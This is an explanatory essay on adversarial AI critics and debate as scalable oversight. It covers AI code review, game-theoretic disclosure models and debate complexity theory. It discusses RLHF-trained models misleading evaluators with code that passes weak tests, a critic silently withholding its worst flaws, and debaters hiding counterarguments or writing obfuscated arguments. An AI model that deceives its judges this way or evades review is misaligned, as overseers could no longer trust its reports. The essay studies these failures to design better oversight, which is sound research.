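# Can an adversarial AI critic be a reliable safety check, and what trust does a human need to rely on it?

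## What is an AI critic, and in what sense could an adversary be trusted?

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in work an AI system has produced and reports them to whoever must decide whether to accept that work. Suppose a programmer has to approve a 1,400-line change to a company's login system. One model wrote the change, and a second model reports that line 212 compares a login's expiry time with the wrong clock, so expired logins keep working. The programmer did not write the code, has half an hour to review it, and had missed the error when reading that line. The programmer must now decide whether to believe the report. They must also decide whether to take the absence of other reported faults as a sign that the remaining 1,399 lines are sound, a decision that is easier to overlook.

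Such a case has three roles. The author model is the AI whose answer, code, proof or plan needs checking. The critic looks for flaws in that work. The judge reads the work and the critique and decides whether to accept the work. Here the judge is the programmer, though in some experiments a weaker AI model plays the part. One model can also fill two of the roles. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated reviewer reads every proposed code change at OpenAI, and that it is the same underlying model as the company's code generator. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

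The programmer's situation is close to a real one. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The company's AI reviewer marked it as critical. The change would have broken the service's login checks. The engineer fixed the problem and said they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a change with a person, so the critic only advises the human judge.

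### Why human approval stopped being enough

Developers train most language models partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters evaluate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This training improves raters' opinion of the answers, which reflects correctness only as far as raters can tell right from wrong. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave an early warning that models trained this way may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss.

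Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For their programming experiment, they first observed how people check programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. To imitate this habit, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after the training, although the share of correct programs barely changed, and the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the tests people tend to write, and its programs were harder to read.

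The same thing happened with questions about long reading passages, where evaluators had three minutes each. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the language models were trained and 65.1% after training in which the reward came from a model of how people rate arguments in this task. The language models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and experts without a time limit would surely have done better. But nobody had instructed these models to deceive anyone, and a reviewer with a queue of other people's code is also under time pressure.

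Human attention is also limited. In the survey that Kerner describes, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes in. Yet 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports even less scrutiny in a simpler task. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before running a command, and users say yes 97% of the time. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify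 handing the approvals to an automated check, and the testers had no codebase of their own to lose. Even with a generous allowance for both facts, human approval is weak evidence that a human examined anything.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a judge supervise AI systems on work the judge could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard formulations, one from 2016 about making good use of limited human oversight and one from 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at the relevant skills. The programmer with half an hour and 1,400 lines may well have both problems. The same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. That seems at odds with a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, in which Trębacz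 (2025) presents OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. Whether the two conflict depends largely on what counts as scalable oversight. The reviewer does help people supervise code they could not fully read. It is less clear whether it would hold up against an author model that was trying to get bad code past it, which Trębacz lists among the risks.

### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observed that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect, and imagined a system trained both to answer and to point out flaws in answers. A reported flaw can itself be bogus, so something must be able to point out what is wrong with the objection, and then with the reply to it. Continuing this process leads to a debate between two sides. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human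 evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques in ordinary prose. They separated answering a question, criticising the answer, and deciding whether the criticism is valid and helpful, which correspond to the roles of author model, critic and judge.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Each system gives its answer, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the theory of debate is an attempt to make this claim precise.

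In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which the consultant scores only if the judge picks its assigned answer, whether or not that answer is true. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the opponent contributes.

A lone critic fits neither description neatly. If it is rewarded for convincing the programmer that the code is broken, and the author model cannot reply, the critic is a consultant arguing for the answer "broken", even if the set-up looks like scrutiny.

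### Two readings of "trusted adversary"

"Trusted adversary" is not an established technical term, and people could mean two quite different things by it.

On one reading, trusting an adversary means trusting its motives. The critic attacks the work, but the judge has evidence that it means to inform. It is an adversary only by role, much as a peer reviewer is. After Bowman's talk, an audience member suggested peer review as a better model for AI systems than debate, since scientists usually find the truth without asking anyone to defend a position they do not hold. Bowman answered that such practices work among people because we are confident that someone who argues for a claim believes it, and that researchers should not assume this about language models. Bowman's own comparison was with a criminal trial, which uses an adversarial procedure because everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

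The other reading is trust in the arrangement, modeled on a trial. The judge has no dependable knowledge of the critic's goals, and relies on incentives and checks that leave the critic with nothing to gain from misleading the judge. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's short public account of the debate proposal, compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors who cannot follow the chemistry may still be able to see which expert had no answer to the other's question.

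Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, an early post from Paul Christiano's blog, most clearly shows what such an arrangement has to withstand. It describes an employer whose staff are all much smarter than the employer. Team A tries to propose a plan that the employer will think is good, and team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't. Team B has a strong incentive to exaggerate. It may insist that a problem is grave but too subtle to explain, and the employer may then have to declare a tie, drop the plan and pay team B nothing. Team B may also hold back criticism of a plan it privately wants the employer to adopt. The post proposes a reward so large that both teams care much more about winning than about what the employer does.

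It is hard to know whether that remedy has worked on a trained model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue from incentives, inferring that a system is mostly honest from its good performance in debate training. One condition is evidence that the debaters are not holding back strong counterarguments that they would rather humans did not learn about. The sketch offers several early ideas for getting such evidence but no established method, and it concludes that, as of 2025, nobody could make a strong argument from incentives.

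Evidence for one kind of trust does little to support the other. A long record of candid reports is evidence about the critic's motives, but the judge may learn little from it about what the critic would do if candour went against its interests. A well-designed reward deters deception only if the critic cares about the reward. Even a critic that sincerely wants to help can misread the code.

For the programmer, the difference matters mostly when the critic reports nothing more. If the programmer can trust both the critic's motives and its skill, "I found nothing else" is an honest opinion from a capable colleague, and so is some evidence that the code has no other flaws. If the programmer is relying on the arrangement instead, the critic's silence is evidence only if the arrangement makes silence risky for the critic. A reward for each confirmed flaw does this in part, because a critic that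 stays quiet forgoes the reward. The company could also plant known errors to test whether the critic reports them. Without some such measure, a critic could truthfully report the flaw on line 212, earn the programmer's confidence, and say nothing about a worse one on line 900.

### What a reliable critic must do

Whichever kind of trust a human places in it, a reliable critic has to report the flaws that exist, invent few, and help the judge tell the real ones from the invented ones. The miss rate, the share of flawed works in which the critic reports no real flaw, measures failure at the first task. A false objection, which reports a flaw that does not exist, is a failure at the second. Either of these two tasks is easy alone, since a critic can avoid misses by objecting to every line and avoid false objections by never objecting.

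Trębacz and colleagues put the balance between them into a formula. Let p be the probability that a comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost to a person of verifying it, and F the damage that a false alarm does. The comment is worth making when

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0,

which is the same as saying that p must exceed (V + F) / (S + F). To take invented numbers, suppose a real bug would cost 100 minutes, a false alarm does 20 minutes' worth of damage, and checking takes 10 minutes. The critic should then speak up whenever it is more than 25% sure. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to about 67%.

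Trębacz recalls dismissing the reviewer's comments on old code as mistaken several times, and finding only after an hour's digging that the reviewer had been right. So the form of a report matters as much as its truth. For line 212, the critic could supply a test that logs in, waits until the login should have expired, and tries to open a protected page. If the page opens, the programmer has seen the flaw and doesn't need to consider the critic's goals. Evidence that the judge can check directly, like this test, is called a certificate. If the critic had written only that the session handling "may be unsafe under load", the programmer would again have to decide whether to believe it.

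The formula also assumes an honest value of p, which an adversary would not supply. OpenAI's developers can tune their reviewer to comment only when it is fairly sure, but a judge who doesn't know a critic's aims has to estimate p from the outside.

Reliance means acting on a critique without checking all of it. Some reliance is unavoidable, because a judge who rechecked everything would have no use for a critic. Too much is dangerous, especially when the critic has raised no problems. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasonably, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many. As a result, a review that finds no bugs is weaker evidence that the code has none, but Trębacz reports that people have begun to assume code is safe to deploy once the reviewer has passed it.

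Average accuracy can hide whether raters trust an AI assistant too much or too little. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an AI fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) recommends separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. If raters do worse with the assistant than without it on the cases it gets wrong, they are trusting it too much. If their accuracy is less than perfect on the cases it gets right, that is a sign they are trusting it too little. The same raters can do both in one experiment, even when the assistant has improved their overall score.

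## Can a critic with interests of its own still be informative?

Suppose the programmer learns that the critic that flagged line 212 earns a reward each time a person rejects a change. The critic has a stake in the decision, as a lobbyist or a barrister does. Economists have studied such advisers since the early 1980s and do not conclude that a listener should ignore them. How much an interested adviser can convey depends on how far its interests differ from the listener's and on whether the listener can check its claims. In these models, a critic "wants" an outcome if its choices favour that outcome, so the results don't depend on any assumption about a trained system's inner life.

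### Claims that the judge cannot check

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. A critic's claim that "the session handling is unsafe", with no test attached, is an example. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it, when the two prefer somewhat different actions. The sender then reveals the fact only roughly. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer their preferences are.

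Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge wants a response that matches the severity, the critic wants one that is 0.1 stronger, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response. If the judge took the critic's figures at face value, the critic would add 0.1 to them, so exact figures cannot be credible. The critic can, however, credibly call a flaw "minor" or "serious". The condition for this case in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) puts the boundary between the two words at 0.5 − 2b, where b is the critic's bias, which gives 0.3 here. A judge who hears "minor" responds at 0.15, the average for that range, and a judge who hears "serious" responds at 0.65. For a flaw of exactly 0.3, the critic would like a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by switching words. At this bias, the critic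 cannot credibly distinguish more than two levels of severity, and once the bias reaches 0.25, even the two words carry no information.

Cheap talk is worthless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. According to Wolitzky's lecture, every equilibrium then leaves both sides as well off as if the sender had babbled, or sent messages unrelated to the facts. A message that improved the judge's decisions would hurt the critic, so the critic would stop sending it. Cheap talk is also worthless from a critic that always wants the same verdict. If saying "this is broken" without evidence made rejection more likely, a critic rewarded for rejections would say it about every change.

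The result about opposed interests, however, does not extend to a sender and receiver who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. A selfish adviser may also be credible about a choice it doesn't care about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which good it sells, so it can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a critic that only wants a rejection might credibly tell the programmer which of two modules is weaker. This credibility is fragile, though, because even a slight preference between the two messages could determine which one the critic sends.

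### Evidence that the critic can hide but not forge

The situation is different if the critic attaches a failing test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Most written critiques probably fall somewhere in between, because they cite a line number that anyone can look up but also make a claim about that line's consequences that few people can assess.

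Suppose an author model wants its code accepted, has run ten tests, and can show the results but not fake them. If all ten passed, it shows them. A judge who sees no results can then rule out ten passes and will expect fewer than nine on average, so an author model with nine passes also does better to show its results. The same reasoning applies to eight passes, then seven, until only an author model with no passes has nothing to gain by showing its results. Economists call this unravelling, and it works because the judge treats missing results as the worst case.

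Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that such a judge may not need competing advisers, but must then be strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the adviser wants. In the example, the programmer must know that the author model has run the tests and which verdict it favours. When the judge lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition between advisers is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

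Gentzkow and Kamenica give the condition for all the information to be revealed in the Milgrom and Roberts model: whatever the facts are, some adviser wants the judge to know them. A critic that gains from rejections and an author model that gains from acceptances meet this condition, provided each has the evidence. Two copies of a model that both gain when the code ships do not meet it, because neither gains from telling the programmer about a flaw.

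Unravelling also requires the judge to know that the sender is informed, and a critic differs in this respect from the author model with its ten tests. A critic can prove a flaw by showing it, but it usually cannot prove that it searched and found nothing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who may know nothing and cannot prove their ignorance. A sender with evidence against its own interests can then stay silent and appear ignorant.

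Their main result is that the effect of adding a second sender depends on whether disclosing or concealing evidence is more costly. If disclosure is costly, a second sender makes the first disclose less. The first sender expects the second one's message to move the judge's belief towards the truth on average, so it gains less from disclosing its own evidence. This happens even when the two have opposing interests, and it can leave the judge worse off than with one sender. If concealment is costlier, perhaps because auditors may discover it and impose a fine, each added sender makes the others disclose more. For AI critics, this suggests penalizing concealment before adding more critics. If a scheme penalizes every objection but never an omission, adding critics may make each one disclose less and leave the judge worse off.

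### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

In those models, the senders already have all the information they will get. A real critic has to search for flaws, and someone has to give it a reason to search hard. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two partisans can be easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. The reason, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*, is that an employer ties the investigators' pay to its decision, which is easier to verify than the information behind it.

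Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can reject a code change, release it, or keep it in testing. One search looks for evidence against the change and another for evidence in its favour. Each costs 1 unit and has an independent 30% chance of success. The company rejects the change if only the first search succeeds, releases it if only the second does, and otherwise keeps it in testing.

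If a single investigator does both searches and is paid for either rejection or release, it has no reason to continue once it has found evidence on one side. A second search would cost another unit and have a 30% chance of cancelling the first finding, which would lose it its pay. Paying it when the change stays in testing is no better, since it could earn that money by doing nothing. The company can instead hire a critic paid only on rejection and a defender paid only on release. The critic finds evidence and the defender doesn't in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of cases, so a reward of about 4.8 units just covers the cost of the critic's search, and the defender needs the same reward. The company gets both searches done and on average pays no more than they cost.

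The order in which the two sides work also matters. If the defender finds evidence early, the critic can no longer bring about a rejection, so it stops looking. To keep it searching, the company would also have to pay for the testing outcome, which means sometimes paying for idleness. Beniers and colleagues show that the company can save money by letting one side finish before the other starts, because it can then base the second side's reward on what the first found. However, this makes the decision slower or, if time is short, reduces the amount of searching. AI code review already follows this order, since the critic starts from the author model's finished work.

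Beniers and colleagues make two assumptions that limit how far this applies to AI critics. They assume that neither side can forge or conceal evidence, and that the employer cannot pay for evidence directly. A programmer who can run a failing test could reward the critic for the test itself, whatever happens to the code change, and would then have much less need for an opposing advocate. The argument for paired advocates is stronger for a strategic plan or a research proposal, where a judge may see both cases and still be unable to tell how much either is worth.

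### What an objection and a silence are worth

The difference between checkable and uncheckable claims is easier to see in figures. Suppose 1,000 pieces of work reach a judge and 300 of them are flawed. The critic exhibits a flaw that the judge can check in 90% of the flawed ones, which is 270. The judge dismisses any objection that fails the check, so every objection that remains is right. The critic has nothing valid to report about the other 730 works, of which 700 are sound and 30 contain flaws it missed. After silence, then, the chance of a flaw is 30/730, or 4.1%. In general, if f is the share of works that are flawed and m is the critic's miss rate,

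chance of a flaw after silence = f × m / (f × m + 1 − f).

If the critic withholds half of the flaws it finds, it shows 135, all of them real. That leaves 165 flawed works among the 865 it doesn't object to, so a work it doesn't object to has a 19.1% chance of being flawed. The miss rate rises from 10% to 55%. A judge who checks each objection finds that all of them are valid in both cases. The only visible difference is that the critic objects to 13.5% of works instead of 27%, which helps only a judge who already knows how many works are flawed.

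The calculation assumes that the critic withholds flaws at random, but a critic with its own aims might choose which flaws to withhold. Suppose 30 of the 300 flawed works contain something disastrous, and the critic stays silent on all 30 while reporting 90% of the rest. The chance of a flaw after silence is then 57/757, or 7.5%, which looks reassuring next to the earlier 19.1%. But all 30 disastrous works get through, whereas a candid critic would have missed about three.

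If the judge cannot check objections, it cannot filter out the false ones. Suppose the critic still objects to 90% of flawed works, but now also to 20% of sound ones. Across 1,000 works, it raises 270 justified objections and 140 unjustified ones. An objection is still useful, because it raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 66%. If the critic objects to everything, an objection leaves that chance at 30%. This is the babbling equilibrium again, and a critic rewarded for rejections will end up there if nobody can check what it says.

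A critic's silence can be less informative when a second adviser with opposing aims covers the same topic. In *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) study interest groups that decide privately how hard to look for evidence. When only one group covers a topic, the decision-maker takes its silence as a sign that it is hiding something unfavourable. When two groups with conflicting aims cover the topic, silence could reflect badly on either, so the decision-maker reacts less to it and both groups have less reason to search. Suppose the example of 1,000 works also has a defender that can prove soundness for 90% of the sound ones. The critic and defender are then both silent on 30 flawed works and 70 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw among these is back to 30%. The judge has still gained overall, because only these 100 works remain unresolved. But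 the model suggests a reason to make a single critic responsible for each kind of flaw, so that the judge can attribute silence to that critic alone.

A judge can often check an objection the critic raises, but a judge who relies on the critic's silence must trust that the critic could find a serious flaw and would report it.

### What philosophers add

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to believe that someone else has that evidence. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have established the result alone. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, Hardwig (1991) argued that the other person must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and have a sound sense of their own limits. A programmer who accepts a critic's silence relies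 on the critic to have these qualities. Truthfulness helps least here, since a critic can say nothing false and still leave out the worst flaw.

To judge whether an expert has these qualities, a novice could use the five sources of evidence that Goldman (2001) proposed in *Experts* for deciding which of two disagreeing experts to believe: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

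A critic's arguments are useful where the judge can check them. Otherwise the judge has to rely on indirect signs, such as which side answered every point, and training may improve these signs without making the critic more accurate. Agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman observed that a guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own word, and agreement among five copies of one model may be little better. Test results and outside audits of critics exist, but they are only as good as the appraisers' ability to recognise a missed flaw.

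The judge of an AI critic has one advantage over Goldman's layperson in assessing interests, because the developer knows exactly what reward it used to train the critic. But that reward does not determine what goals the critic learned.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson cannot follow the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction, but can look up on the day and see whether the eclipse happens. A critic builds this kind of record when it raises an objection and a test then fails as it predicted. Staying silent mostly adds nothing to the record, because an unreported flaw may surface months later or never. The critic that withheld half its findings had a perfect record on everything the judge could see.

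*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to decide between conflicting experts: assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts. Goldman and later writers chose to assess the experts, since a novice has little hope of out-thinking an expert on the expert's own subject. A critic's report can be a partial exception, because a programmer who runs a failing test from the report has to that extent assessed the issue. For lines the critic didn't comment on, the programmer still has to assess the critic.

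Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trust, which depends on the other's good will, from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had overslept they would have been disappointed, not betrayed. Shoppers who have stopped trusting other people may still rely on those people's fear of security guards to keep poison out of the food. By Baier's standard, what the previous section called trust in the arrangement is reliance, and only trust in motives is trust. Her account also explains why silence is the harder case. To trust others is to leave something one cares about in their hands, with some discretion over how to look after it, and a critic has most discretion over what it leaves out.

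A programmer with half an hour cannot settle whether an AI system can have good will. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, avoid the question by defining trust relative to a contract, a particular behaviour that the user expects the system to maintain. One contract might be "reports every login flaw it finds", and another "never reports a flaw that isn't there". The same critic may deserve trust on one and not on the other. On their account, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the user's trust would change if the trustworthiness did. A company could test this by secretly replacing the critic with a version that withholds half its findings, while keeping the change away from live systems. If the programmers still approved code at the same rate when the critic reported no flaws, their trust in the original critic's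 silence was unwarranted, even if that critic had withheld nothing. To pass the test, they would need evidence about missed flaws, for example from errors the company had planted.

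## Why can checking a critique be easier than checking the work?

A critic may need days to find an input that crashes a program, but the programmer can confirm the crash in seconds by running the program on that input. In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, questions like "does some short input crash this program?" belong to a class called NP, where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. There is often no such evidence for a "no" answer, because nobody can try every input. Debate protocols are meant to extend quick checking to claims that no single piece of evidence can settle, including the claim that the work has no flaw.

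### Halving a dispute

Suppose A, the author model, claims that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to 51,300. The judge has time for a few small sums and can look up only one entry. B, the critic, disputes the total, so A must give totals for the first and last 512 entries, say 25,100 and 26,200. The judge checks that these add up to 51,300. If they do and A's total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must also be wrong, and B picks the half it says is wrong. A then splits that half into two groups of 256, B picks again, and so on. After ten rounds a single entry is left, and the judge looks it up to check the value A has given for it. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions.

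If A's total was right, A can answer truthfully at every step and will win whichever halves B picks. If the total was wrong, B can win only by picking a half with a wrong total every time, because after one bad choice, everything A says about the remaining entries can be true. If A has misreported one entry, B will reach it once in 1,024 debates by guessing. If B picks correctly 90% of the time at each step, it will reach the entry in 35% of debates, and even at 99% it will fail in about one debate in ten.

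The judge must also be right about the last step, and high average accuracy is not enough. If the judge would misread just one of the 1,024 entries, a dishonest A that knows which one can put its error there and win every time. A dishonest B can use the same entry by steering a dispute about a correct total towards it.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows this. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Both players were search programs that could consult the judge as often as they liked, so they played close to their best. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the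 digits 8 and 9. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance.

### What perfect debaters could settle

The ledger is a simple case of a much more general result. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question q, let H be the judge's verdict after reading the debate, with 1 meaning that A wins. A has a winning strategy if

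there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where A chooses the odd-numbered statements and B the even-numbered ones. With a single statement by A, this is NP. Each further round allows harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The number of possible games is astronomical, but two perfect players need to play only one of them, and a novice can count the score at the end.

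The result assumes optimal play, in which each side always makes the best move available. For the hardest questions in PSPACE, that would take debaters with essentially unlimited computing power. The result shows that the side with the truth has a winning strategy, but not that a trained model will find it. Irving and colleagues also did not know whether nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest, and they knew of no theory that guarantees stable training. They described a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one starts lying again and wins for a while. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute.

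### Estimate, challenge, check

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for a protocol that ordinary computers could follow. It had to be "doubly efficient", meaning that the honest debater should need little more effort than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge should need far less. They used two debaters because they treated human judgement as a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. Computer scientists have powerful methods for checking the work of a single untrusted machine, but the main theorems behind those methods fail in general once a computation depends on such a black box.

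Their simplest protocol replaces the ten rounds of the ledger dispute with one exchange. A writes out all 1,023 additions, B names one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that addition. B has to redo the whole calculation to find the error, about as much work as A did.

This version relies on cross-examination, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. A lying debater then has to keep its story consistent across copies that cannot coordinate. Questioning a separate copy of a language model only requires asking the question again with the earlier messages removed.

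Most tasks that need human judgement also involve uncertainty, because people disagree. The researchers give the example of a model that reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Part of its job is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws.

1. A estimates how people would judge each study. It might say that a human rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study with probability 75%. The protocol then draws "flawed" or "not flawed" at random with those odds, and the review continues from there.
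2. B makes its own estimate. If the two differ too much, B can stop the debate and challenge A's figure.
3. If B challenges, the judge puts that one question to human raters. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and B wins if it isn't. If B never challenges, the result of the review stands.

The random draw in the first step fixes a problem in the earlier theory. Irving and colleagues had warned that their halving method fails for processes that involve chance, because a dishonest A could choose a series of chance outcomes that each look plausible but lead to a very improbable result. In the newer protocol, A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the draw. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot control the outcome.

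A dishonest A could still shift every estimate by an amount too small for the raters to detect. Over 1,000 steps, shifts of 0.001 could add up to a reversed conclusion. The theorem therefore applies only to tasks that are stable enough to meet a Lipschitz condition, which means that if no single probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of a "yes" at the end must shift by less than K × ε, for some number K. A larger K means a less stable task, so the judge has to detect smaller discrepancies. Detecting a discrepancy half as large takes about four times as many ratings, so the number of human judgements in the theorem grows with K². If K doesn't depend on the length of the task, neither does the number of judgements. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and checking this way no longer reduces the number of human judgements needed.

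Under these conditions the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise that rate as close to 100% as desired. But the number of judgements can be fixed and still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, checking one disputed estimate would take about 20 million ratings. The researchers presumably chose those constants to keep the proof simple, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The caffeine example suggests that they have an ordinary panel of raters in mind, but the theorem doesn't cover a panel that small.

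The theorem also covers only tasks where a person could in principle check every step by reading a full written account of the work, which leaves out many tasks. It assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. It allows for raters who disagree, but the researchers leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Without the requirement for a checkable account, A might produce an obfuscated argument, whose error B cannot find with a reasonable amount of work.

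Brown-Cohen and colleagues want human raters only during training. When people later use the system, they trust A's output as long as B raises no objection. They are then in the same position as the programmer who has heard nothing about line 900. B's silence is informative only if B has learned, from disputes that people judged, to object whenever it finds an error.

### How little the judge must read

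*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays its best. The paper proves that debate can efficiently settle exactly those questions for which this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information allowed for each question length. For a question one million bits long, the judge needs to read about 20 bits.

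The upper limit comes from a version of cross-examination. Any fixed calculation can be laid out as a circuit of simple gates, each combining two bits into one. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are s gates, B needs log₂ s bits to name one. The judge reads those bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs, so

bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3.

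For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23. The same method can reduce the judge's work in a longer debate. A also writes out the calculation the judge would have made to reach a verdict, B looks for an error in it, and the judge checks only the gate B names.

No protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads determines which of two places it reads next, so a judge that reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so it must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

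These figures count the bits the judge reads, not the time needed to check them. To check one clause of a contract, a person has to know what its terms mean and which other clauses it depends on. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and A may have to write an enormous transcript. The judge can read so little of it only because B has checked the rest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge takes away from the debate by choosing winning arguments that also serve another purpose.

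### Challenging an argument without finding the error

All of these protocols need a B that can find the error, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that B can sometimes win without knowing where it is. Suppose A defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and lists 66 of them as evidence. If A is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. B can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of hitting a false one. But if A lists only 50 papers, a single false example is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it.

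The new protocol lets B object to the second argument on the grounds that it is too fragile. To measure fragility, B gives each sub-claim a weight. Every set of sub-claims whose falsehood would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and B makes the sum of the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. For the 66 papers, B gives each a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If ρ exceeds a limit set in advance, A loses at once. Otherwise B picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to its weight, A breaks it down, and the process repeats until the judge can assess a sub-claim directly.

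If A's original claim is false, B has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false one after d levels. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would mean checking 970,299.

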